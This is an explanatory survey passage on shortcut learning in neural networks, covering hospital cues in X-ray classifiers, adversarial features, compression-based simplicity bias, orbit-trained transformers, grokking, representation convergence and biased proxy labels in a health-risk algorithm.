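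Another network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the source, because in a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 out of 49 regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

A network's ability to identify the hospital doesn't prove that the pneumonia classifier relied on it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built training sets of the same size, with half the data from each hospital and pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

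| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the classifier did on images from familiar hospitals and the worse it did on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that the classifier used information about which hospital an image came from, although the Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

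Testing at another hospital would not expose every shortcut of this kind. Zech and colleagues mention *pneumothorax*, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A classifier that detects the tube could do well at any hospital where many of the X-rays show patients already being treated. It would fail in an emergency department, where patients have no tube yet and need the diagnosis most.

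### Patterns that people cannot see

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a model give a wrong answer. A 2019 experiment showed that some of these errors come from patterns that do predict the label. Before then, researchers had often treated such errors as accidents of training on too few examples.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, built a training set in three steps:

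1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels very slightly, until an ordinary trained classifier answers "cat".
3. Label the altered image "cat", although to a person it still shows a dog.

They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. In one version, they chose the new class at random for each image. In another, they gave all images of a given class the same wrong label.

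| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed new class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed version is the harder test, because a network that learns what people see in the images will give wrong answers. If the rule labeled all dogs "cat", a network that learned the visible shape of a dog would call dogs in the test set cats. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy was still more than four times chance, so it must have learned from the tiny alterations.

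Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge two qualifications to their explanation. Gabriel Goh found that in the random version, a little visible information about the new class leaks into the altered images, which is enough on its own to give a small amount of test accuracy. Such a leak can't explain the accuracy in the fixed version, where visible features mislead the network. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern, so the explanation does not cover all adversarial examples.

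People may also be able to see the patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a study in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images and did well above chance on most of them. The essay also accepts that the patterns predict labels on new data and are not just noise in one training set.

A larger sample usually removes a coincidental correlation, but it reinforces one that holds throughout the source. The training loss also has no term that favours features people can see. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that ears and a tail are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

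### Shortcuts in newer models

Researchers have recently found both visible and invisible shortcuts in networks trained on much larger collections. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and software leave in an image, such as those of JPEG compression. These traces can predict what a photograph shows because, for example, photographers tend to use longer focal lengths for football than for plots of land.

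To test whether such correlations cause the reliance, Stojnić and colleagues assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings. They recompressed a chosen share of the images with their class's setting and the rest with random settings, then trained a ResNet-50 on them. As the share grew large, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images compressed by the same scheme. The networks also became more sensitive to traces of other processing, such as resizing, that the researchers had not linked to the classes.

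A similar experiment used 6.4 million captioned web photographs and their real camera settings. Choosing photographs to strengthen the link between subject and settings made the trained models more easily distracted by the camera, and weakening the link tended to make them less so.

*Vision-language models*, which use words to answer questions about images, also rely on visible context. In *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a baseline model was tested on images that showed an object's usual surroundings or other cues but not the object itself. It still reported the object in 56% to 65% of them. This is the reverse of the cow problem, like a classifier reporting a cow in an empty meadow.

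Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected questions that the model GPT-4o got wrong because of a misleading cue. In one example, the image shows a person walking with ski poles, and the model answered that the person was skiing. The researchers generated images with and without each cue, and kept a question only if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points. This left 124 kinds of shortcut.

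None of the 15 models tested scored above 37.9% on the original questions, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%. These figures exaggerate how common the problem is, because the questions were chosen because GPT-4o got them wrong. Of its 11,225 errors, only 194 passed both the automatic and the human check for a misleading cue. On the generated images, a somewhat fairer test, the best model, o4-mini, scored 51%, compared with 82% on ordinary questions.

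A language model can use the grammar of a sentence as a shortcut. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open model OLMo-2 on facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, always appeared in its own sentence pattern. They then put facts of one kind into the pattern of another.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy, usual pattern | Accuracy, pattern from another subject |
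|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.40 |

The largest model did no better than the smallest on an unfamiliar pattern. When the researchers kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, all three models still gave the original answer at least 90% of the time, which shows that they relied partly on the pattern instead of the meaning.

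Here the researchers had put the correlation into the data themselves. The evidence that it arises in ordinary training is more mixed. Shaib and colleagues tested released models on judging the sentiment of short messages. OLMo-2's accuracy on prompts reworded with synonyms fell from 0.85 to 0.48 when the prompts used a pattern from another task. Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy was 0.33 either way, and on a second task it fell only from 0.84 to 0.81.

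### Description length, or when a longer rule is worth its cost

Simplicity bias favors the simplest adequate rule, but the stronger the evidence against a simple rule, the more a complicated one can gain by fitting better. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) expresses this trade-off as a formula by treating learning as compression.

Suppose that two people have the same photographs, but only one of them has the labels and wants to send them in as few bits as possible. The sender can first describe a rule for predicting the labels, then send whatever the rule leaves uncertain. The second part costs the rule's logarithmic loss on each label, with logarithms to base 2 so that the result is in bits. Some of this cost is unavoidable, because even the best possible prediction leaves some labels uncertain. It is the same for every rule, so it doesn't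 affect the choice. For N examples, the rest of the cost is

total cost = L + N · D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and D is its average excess cost per label, compared with the best possible prediction. The hypothesis is that a trained network behaves roughly like the rule with the lowest total cost.

An invented example shows how the choice depends on N. Suppose that three rules are available for a collection of photographs from several farms:

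- A shortcut, such as "grass means cow", costs 100 bits to describe and 0.2 bits per example.
- The robust rule, which uses the animal's shape, costs 1,000 bits and 0.05 bits per example.
- A rule that recognizes each farm and uses its particular habits costs 10,000 bits and nothing per example.

The farm rule has no excess cost because the farm provides extra information about the label. For example, if one farm photographs only its cows, even a blurred shape in its pictures is certain to be a cow. The total costs are as follows.

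| Examples | Shortcut | Robust rule | Farm rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **300** | 1,050 | 10,000 |
| 6,000 | **1,300** | **1,300** | 10,000 |
| 50,000 | 10,100 | **3,500** | 10,000 |
| 180,000 | 36,100 | **10,000** | **10,000** |
| 1,000,000 | 200,100 | 51,000 | **10,000** |

The robust rule takes 900 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.15 bits per example, so it gives a shorter total description after 900/0.15 = 6,000 examples. The farm rule takes another 9,000 bits to describe and saves another 0.05 bits per example, so it gives the shortest total after 9,000/0.05 = 180,000 examples. The learner therefore prefers the robust rule between 6,000 and 180,000 examples. With more data, it switches to the farm rule, which predicts better on these farms but may fail on a new one.

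There may be no such range. If the farm rule took only 1,200 bits to describe, it would overtake the shortcut at 5,500 examples, before the robust rule could. Something like this may have happened with the X-rays, where the hospital was easy to recognize. Given the shares of pneumonia at the two hospitals, knowing the hospital saves about 0.15 bits per label on average. When the shares are equal, knowing the hospital saves nothing, and in that case the classifier did equally well in Indiana.

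### How well the account predicts trained networks

Marty and colleagues tested the hypothesis on a modified version of Colored MNIST, a collection of coloured handwritten digits. The task was to decide whether a digit is at least 5. The digit's shape was the intended feature, and its colour was a shortcut.

In one experiment, colour gave the right answer for 75% of the images and shape for all of them. Networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on more.

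In another, the researchers reversed 15% of the labels, which limited a rule based on shape to 85% accuracy. The images came from two simulated sources of equal size. In one source, green meant a small digit and red a large one. The colours were swapped in the other, so colour helped predict the label only if the source was known. A column of pixels at the edge of each image revealed the source, but using it required learning 100 arbitrary patterns, 50 per source. A network that learned them could combine source and colour to predict every label, including the reversed ones. With a moderate number of images the networks relied on shape, but with many they relied on the source patterns instead, so more data from the same two sources made them less robust.

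Across variations of these experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Most of the variations changed how well a feature predicted the label or how many patterns the network had to learn. For example, noisier colours made the networks stop relying on colour sooner, as the formula predicts.

The test is narrower than this correlation suggests. Nobody can measure the shortest description of a neural network, so Marty and colleagues estimated L from how quickly a network learns each feature when the others carry no information. A feature that takes many examples to learn counts as complex. The account therefore predicts which feature a network will use when several are informative from how quickly it learns each one alone, but it does not explain why some features are faster to learn. The networks also had only two hidden layers, and the features were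 easy to separate. Even in this simple setting, the networks moved gradually from one feature to another, while the theory predicts a sudden switch. The theory does not yet cover ordinary photographs, where many partly useful features overlap.

### More data or different data

In the formula, more examples from the same source raise N but leave each rule's D unchanged, while different kinds of examples change D. Suppose the designers of the invented cow classifier add enough cows on sand and empty meadows to raise the shortcut's D from 0.2 to 0.5 bits per example. The robust rule then overtakes the shortcut at 2,000 examples instead of 6,000. If they also choose the photographs so that the farm reveals nothing more about the label, the farm rule loses its advantage and the upper limit disappears.

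The size of a collection can therefore be a poor guide to its shortcuts. Stojnić and colleagues compared image classifiers trained on ImageNet and on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with more classes. The link between compression settings and classes is weak in both collections, but stronger in the larger one (0.067 versus 0.047, on a scale from 0 to 1). For all four network designs, the models trained on the larger collection were more sensitive to the traces. Small differences in training may account for part of this, but the experiments with artificial compression support the same conclusion.

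Adding training data can make a model worse, even when the data comes from a place where the model will be used. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on chest X-rays from one hospital, then added images from a second and tested on both. They grouped the test images by hospital and by whether the patient had the disease, then recorded the accuracy of the worst of the four groups. Adding the second hospital's images lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 combinations of hospitals and diagnoses. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose in the groups where guessing the diagnosis from the hospital gives the right answer and fell in the others, as one would expect if the classifier had learned to use the hospital as a shortcut.

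Compton and colleagues also discarded images until both hospitals had the same share of patients with the disease. This balancing improved the result in 45 of the 47 cases, but it made two hospitals better than one in only 33 of them. Of the 61 cases where the second hospital had helped, balancing worsened the result in 26, probably because it discarded useful images.

Even a small number of examples chosen to separate the rules can have a large effect. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated images in which a misleading cue pointed to the wrong answer. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4% on kinds of cue absent from this training set, but its performance on ordinary questions fell by about 14%. One possible reason is that the most obvious answer was wrong in all these images, so a model could do well on them by learning a new shortcut, which is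 to avoid obvious answers.

There is also evidence that larger and more varied training sets help. In Compton and colleagues' experiments, adding images from the second hospital improved results for the worst-performing group in 61 of 108 cases. It still did so in 49% of cases when they kept the total number of images fixed, so variety accounted for much of the benefit. Zech and colleagues' classifier trained on two hospitals had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for classifiers trained on one, although the margins of error overlap. A model can use a shortcut and still learn more about pneumonia from the extra images.

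Earlier training on other data may help for a similar reason. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has already learned much of what a robust rule needs, which makes the rule easier to learn and so reduces the number of examples required. This would fit D'Amour and colleagues' results on ObjectNet, where BiT was right about twice as often as ResNet-50 after training on far more images. But BiT was also a larger network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, and even BiT did much worse on ObjectNet than on standard photographs.

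## Can a model predict well without learning the rule behind the data?

A model can be right on every test it has been given and still use a different rule from the one that produced the data. As with a shortcut, the difference shows up only when someone gives the model an input or a task on which the two rules give different answers.

Planetary motion is a good example, because it has two well-known rules. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. An astronomer can fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions and continue along it to predict later ones. Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from a law of force, in which m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant:

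F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

For one planet and one sun, both rules predict the same positions. They differ if a passing star pulls the planet off its ellipse, or if someone asks for the force on the planet instead of its next position.

### A Transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested which kind of rule a network learns from orbits. They simulated ten million solar systems with one to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They then trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token, as a language model does.

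The model's predictions were very accurate, even for solar systems outside the training set. They accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions (measured by R²). For predictions one step ahead, the mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than it would be for a prediction that the planets stood still.

To find out whether the model had also learned Newton's mechanics, Vafa and colleagues developed the *inductive bias probe*. It tests which functions the network prefers when data are scarce. A supposed rule behind the data, which they call a *world model*, assigns a state φ(x) to each input x. If the network has learned that rule, then after a little training on a new task it should extrapolate according to the state. The probe has four steps:

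1. Invent labels that depend only on the state.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on a small set of inputs with these labels.
3. Record the copy's predictions on other inputs.
4. Repeat with many sets of invented labels, and compare how the copies treat each pair of inputs.

The simplest of their test cases is a walker on a line with five positions, who starts at position 1 and can step right, step left or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so a model that keeps track of the position should give them the same label, whatever the new task is. If m(x) is a fine-tuned copy's answer, the probe measures two things:

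- respecting state: the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′)
- distinguishing state: 1 minus the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

Both scores are needed, because a model that gives every input the same answer treats inputs with the same state alike but does not tell different states apart. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

A planet's state consists of six numbers: two masses, two coordinates of relative position and two of relative velocity. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Transformer on 100 datasets of 100 examples each, with labels that were simple functions of these numbers. They compared its extrapolations with those of an *oracle*, a simple model given the true state as input. The Transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same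 state.

### Five laws of gravity

In a second experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force on a planet. They then applied *symbolic regression*, an automatic search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the model's predictions. They repeated the search on five random samples of solar systems, calling each sample a galaxy.

| Sample | Formula that best fits the predicted force |
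|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) · 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance r. The same search on the oracle's predictions recovered Newton's law all five times.

Symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers, even if those numbers are badly wrong predictions. The table is therefore strong evidence that the fine-tuned model did not apply Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it applied five other laws.

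The comparison with the oracle is also slightly uneven, because the oracle received the masses while the Transformer had to infer them from positions, and a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its own motion. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labelled points from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance still varied along the orbit. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body noticeably moves the other. The formula for that model was m₁/exp(r), which correctly decreases with distance but is still wrong.

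Three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did poorly on a smaller version of the task. Each received the positions in five solar systems and ten force values per system, and had to fill in the remaining forces. The prompt did not label the values as forces, so the models had to recognize this as well as apply the law.

### Legal moves without the board

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello, a game in which two players place tiles on a board of 64 squares. They trained five kinds of network on only the move records of 20 million games, although the legal next moves depend on the whole board. Every network's top prediction was a legal move at least 99.2% of the time, according to the detailed results (the main text gives about 90%). On the five-position line, the top prediction was always legal. The probe gave much lower scores.

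| Network | Line: respects state | Line: distinguishes state | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The Transformer did worst on the line. The other four designs update a running summary as they read a sequence, which suits a task where each token changes a position.

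All five networks were more likely to confuse two states if the legal next moves were the same. On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same three moves, and in Othello many different boards allow the same set of moves. For the Transformer on Othello, the score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the legal moves matched and 0.63 when they differed. In another test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, and it often produced a wrong board with exactly the right legal moves. One might expect this, because the training loss depends on the board only through the next move.

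The networks had still learned a good deal about the board. After fine-tuning to tell which colour had more tiles, the pretrained Transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random parameters. The probe scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 500 examples instead of 100, the Transformer's score for distinguishing boards rose to 0.85, but its score for respecting them fell to 0.58. The networks therefore seem to have learned part of the board's state, but in a form they did not apply consistently to new tasks.

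### When the network reads only two points

The failure on orbits may come from choices in the set-up rather than from next-token prediction itself. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined three of these choices.

The first was dividing the coordinates into bins. Each bin starts training with its own random vector, so neighbouring bins are initially no more related than distant ones. Liu and colleagues tried to recover each bin's coordinate from its vector in the model that Vafa and colleagues had released, using a *linear probe*, a weighted sum fitted to predict the coordinate. The R² was only 0.86, and the recovered positions for a circular orbit formed four blurred clusters. A network with such a poor map cannot accurately compute the distances that gravity depends on.

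More data improves the map, but using more bins makes it harder to learn. In a simplified task with one oscillating coordinate, the unexplained share 1 − R² was roughly proportional to V^1.33 / D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to reach the same R².

Liu and colleagues then gave the network the coordinates as plain numbers, so it no longer had to learn a map. But when the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, small errors now accumulated until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network robust to such errors, and it then predicted more accurately than the best version with bins.

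Even so, the network did not represent forces precisely until the researchers changed a third choice, the number of past positions it could read. Newton's law needs only two. For a short time step Δt and a sun of mass M at the origin, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − Δt² · GM · r(t)/|r(t)|³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the third bends the path toward the sun. For example, in a circular orbit of radius 1 with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, a planet now at (1, 0) was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one step earlier. The straight line leads to (1.0199, 0.1987), and the force term moves this to (0.9799, 0.1987). The true next position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

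With a context of two positions, a linear probe could read the force from the network's activations with an R² of about 0.999. For the values that describe the ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes, the R² was about 0.9. With a context of 100 positions, it was about 0.998 for the ellipse and 0.9 for the force. The network with the longer context also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. Choosing the model with the lowest prediction error would therefore have meant choosing the one that encoded the Newtonian force less accurately.

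The long-context network did find a rule, that the orbits are ellipses, which is true of the data but narrower than Newton's. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would do better in situations unlike its training data, but they do not test this.

Their data were simpler than those of Vafa and colleagues, with a single time interval and the same GM in every orbit. In the original data, the sun's mass varied from system to system, and two positions do not reveal it, so a network with a context of two could not have predicted those orbits accurately. Linear probes also show only that a network contains information, not that it uses it. Vafa and colleagues tested how a model behaves on a new task, so a network that encodes force with an R² of 0.999 might still fail their inductive bias probe.

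### A rule that researchers could read from the weights

*Modular addition*, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, provides stronger evidence of a learned rule. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 20 = 7. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small Transformers on part of the table for this and similar operations. The networks fitted the training examples long before they could fill in the missing entries. In the best-known case, division modulo 97, training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the missing entries took almost a million steps to reach that level. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalization *grokking*.

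Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113. The final network treats each number as an angle, with ω = 2πk/113 for a few whole numbers k. It represents a and b by their sines and cosines and combines them with the standard identities for the sum of two angles, such as

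cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa · cos ωb − sin ωa · sin ωb

The score for each possible answer c is then a weighted sum of terms cos ω(a + b − c), where ω = 2πk/113. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c equals a + b modulo 113. For example, if a = 100, b = 20 and c = 7, then a + b − c is 113, which gives a whole number of turns. With a single value of k, the closest wrong answer would still have a cosine of 0.9985. The network therefore uses several values of k, and different wrong answers come close for each.

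Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network relied on this method. Removing the few frequencies they had identified ruined its performance, while removing everything else did not. A linear probe cannot show this kind of reliance. They also found that the method developed gradually while accuracy on new pairs was still poor, much like the hidden progress on sparse parities. Training included *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters, and in the last phase the network lost what it had memorized.

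The network had therefore found a rule that works for all pairs, including the 70% that were not in its training data. A person would write a different rule, which is to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more. Both rules give the same answer on every input, so the learned function matches the intended concept even though the network computes it in an unfamiliar way. The task is unusually favourable because it has a short, exact rule, no noise and few enough inputs for researchers to check them all.

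### Do large models converge on the same representation?

Nobody can write down the rule behind photographs or ordinary text, so researchers cannot compare a network's computation with it, but they can compare networks with one another. If networks trained in different ways organize their inputs similarly, the structure of the world may be the common cause.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the representations of networks trained on different data, even on images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A *representation* here is the list of numbers that a network computes internally for an input. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall.

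Their main test uses 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair i, it finds the k = 10 images that a vision model represents most similarly to image i, and the ten captions that a language model represents most similarly to caption i. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

overlap = (1/n) · Σᵢ |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

Language models that predicted text better had more overlap with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more alike.

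Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, and simplicity bias favours the same simple solution in each of them. But the highest overlap between vision and language models was only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance and 1 for identical neighbours. They leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment. They also accept that two models cannot fully converge if their data contain different information, as with the sight of a solar eclipse and a description of it. A 2025 study by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, cited in *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), supports this point. It found that alignment depended on how much information the two kinds of data shared.

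### How much of the similarity is real?

Some of the reported similarity between models comes from their size. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) examined *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares the similarities between all inputs instead of only the nearest neighbours. Even two sets of unrelated random vectors get a positive CKA, and it grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Deeper models also tend to score higher because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

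Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the images, recomputing the best score and repeating this 200 times in their tests. If 95% of the shuffled scores are below τ, the corrected score is

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

where s is the original score. For example, a CKA of 0.5 becomes 0.17 if τ is 0.4. After correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the overlap of nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree about which inputs are neighbours, but not about the distances between them.

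In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this. They show that the correction can remove a trend because the chance level of the best match among layers varies from model to model. In one family of language models, the correction changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected CKA kept the sign of its trend with model size. They consider it an open question whether the models also converge on distances.

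The small number of images is also disputed. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection from 1,024 image-caption pairs to 15 million, the overlap for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, a photograph of a car may have only a few other cars as possible neighbours, so both models give the same ones. In a large collection, its nearest neighbours may be cars in the same pose for the vision model, but captions about the same make of car for the language model. The overlap did not decline this way between models trained on the same kind of data. The overlap between image and text models was also stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of all pairs. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also found that overlap rose with better language models but levelled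 off for recent ones.

Shi and colleagues attribute the decline at least partly to the measure, because ten neighbours cover a much smaller distance in a larger collection. The scores of 0.135 and 0.008 therefore measure agreement over different distances, which is still compatible with the claim that agreement is coarse. They raise a similar objection to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which reports agreement on a larger scale. That paper compares *minimum spanning trees*, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by two models joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeat the evidence from neighbours.

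### Would a shared representation express the intended concept?

Even complete convergence would not show that models had learned what their designers meant. Huh and colleagues prove convergence for an idealized learner that distinguishes events that occur close together in time from events picked at random. Apart from a constant, the similarity that it learns between two events a and b is their *pointwise mutual information*:

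PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

If every event has exactly one picture and one word, a learner trained on pictures and one trained on words learn the same similarities between things. If cows and grass occur together four times as often as they would by chance, for example, their similarity is log 4, or about 1.39, in both learners. The shared representation accurately records which things occur together, and so places cows near grass, but it does not separate what makes an animal a cow from where cows usually stand.

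*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related philosophical objection, that agreement between models may partly reflect shared spurious correlations. It argues that deciding what a representation stands for requires studying how the whole system uses it. Huh and colleagues limit their own claim to systems that must do well on many tasks, and accept that a single-purpose system may do better with shortcuts.

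Similar representations do not always lead to similar answers either. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. The average similarity between the models' representations, measured by CKA, was 0.875 in the layers before a linear probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the later layers. Conversely, Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which models behaved alike even though their internal representations did not match.

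Usama and Chang did not apply the correction for chance that Gröger and colleagues propose to their scores. In one of their checks, untrained networks with random parameters had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained networks. The high similarity in the early layers may therefore come largely from the shared architecture.

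## What happens when the labels do not express the concept?

The networks that learned orbits and modular addition were trained on correct data. Many other models are trained on labels that only stand in for what the designers want, because the real quantity is hard to measure or judge. Such a model can match the labelled target on every input and still not have learned the intended concept.

### Why better training can make a model worse

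Write t(x) for the average label that an input x receives, and c(x) for the value that the intended concept gives it. With the squared error, the expected loss of a function f has two parts:

E[(f(x) − y)²] = E[(f(x) − t(x))²] + E[(t(x) − y)²]

The second part does not depend on f, so more data, a larger network or a better optimizer can lower the expected loss only by bringing f closer to t. Once f equals t, its error relative to the concept is E[(t(x) − c(x))²], and more examples with the same kind of labels cannot reduce it.

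On the way to t, the model may come closer to the concept and then move away from it. Suppose the annotators skip every cow smaller than a thumbnail, so 100 of 1,000 test photographs, all showing distant herds, have the label "no cow". The model answers correctly on the other 900. Early in training it has not yet learned the annotators' size limit, and it answers "cow" for 60 of the herds. Later it has learned the limit exactly and answers "no cow" for all 100.

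| Stage of training | Herds it calls "cow" | Accuracy by the labels | Accuracy by the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60 of 100 | 94% | 96% |
| Late | 0 of 100 | 100% | 90% |

A held-out test would show an improvement, because its labels come from the same annotators.

Random labelling errors do less harm than systematic ones, which depend on the input. If annotators choose the wrong label for 10% of photographs regardless of what the photographs show, the average label is 0.9 for a cow and 0.1 for anything else. A model that fits these averages is always right after rounding, and more data helps it fit them. Designers often accept some systematic error when they use a *proxy label*, a quantity that is easy to record and correlates with the one they care about.

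### Health costs in place of health needs

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. They choose patients partly with commercial algorithms that, by industry estimates, cover about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, outputs and training objective of one widely used algorithm, along with the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

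The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year. The health system used this prediction as a risk score. It automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

Obermeyer and colleagues checked whether the score was *calibrated* across races, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score go on to have the same average outcome. The score was roughly calibrated for costs but not for health.

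| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The two results are compatible because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer access to care, less trust in doctors and discrimination. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts costs accurately will give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick White patient.

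To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for health, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. But missed diagnoses would probably hide part of the disparity rather than create it. Measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

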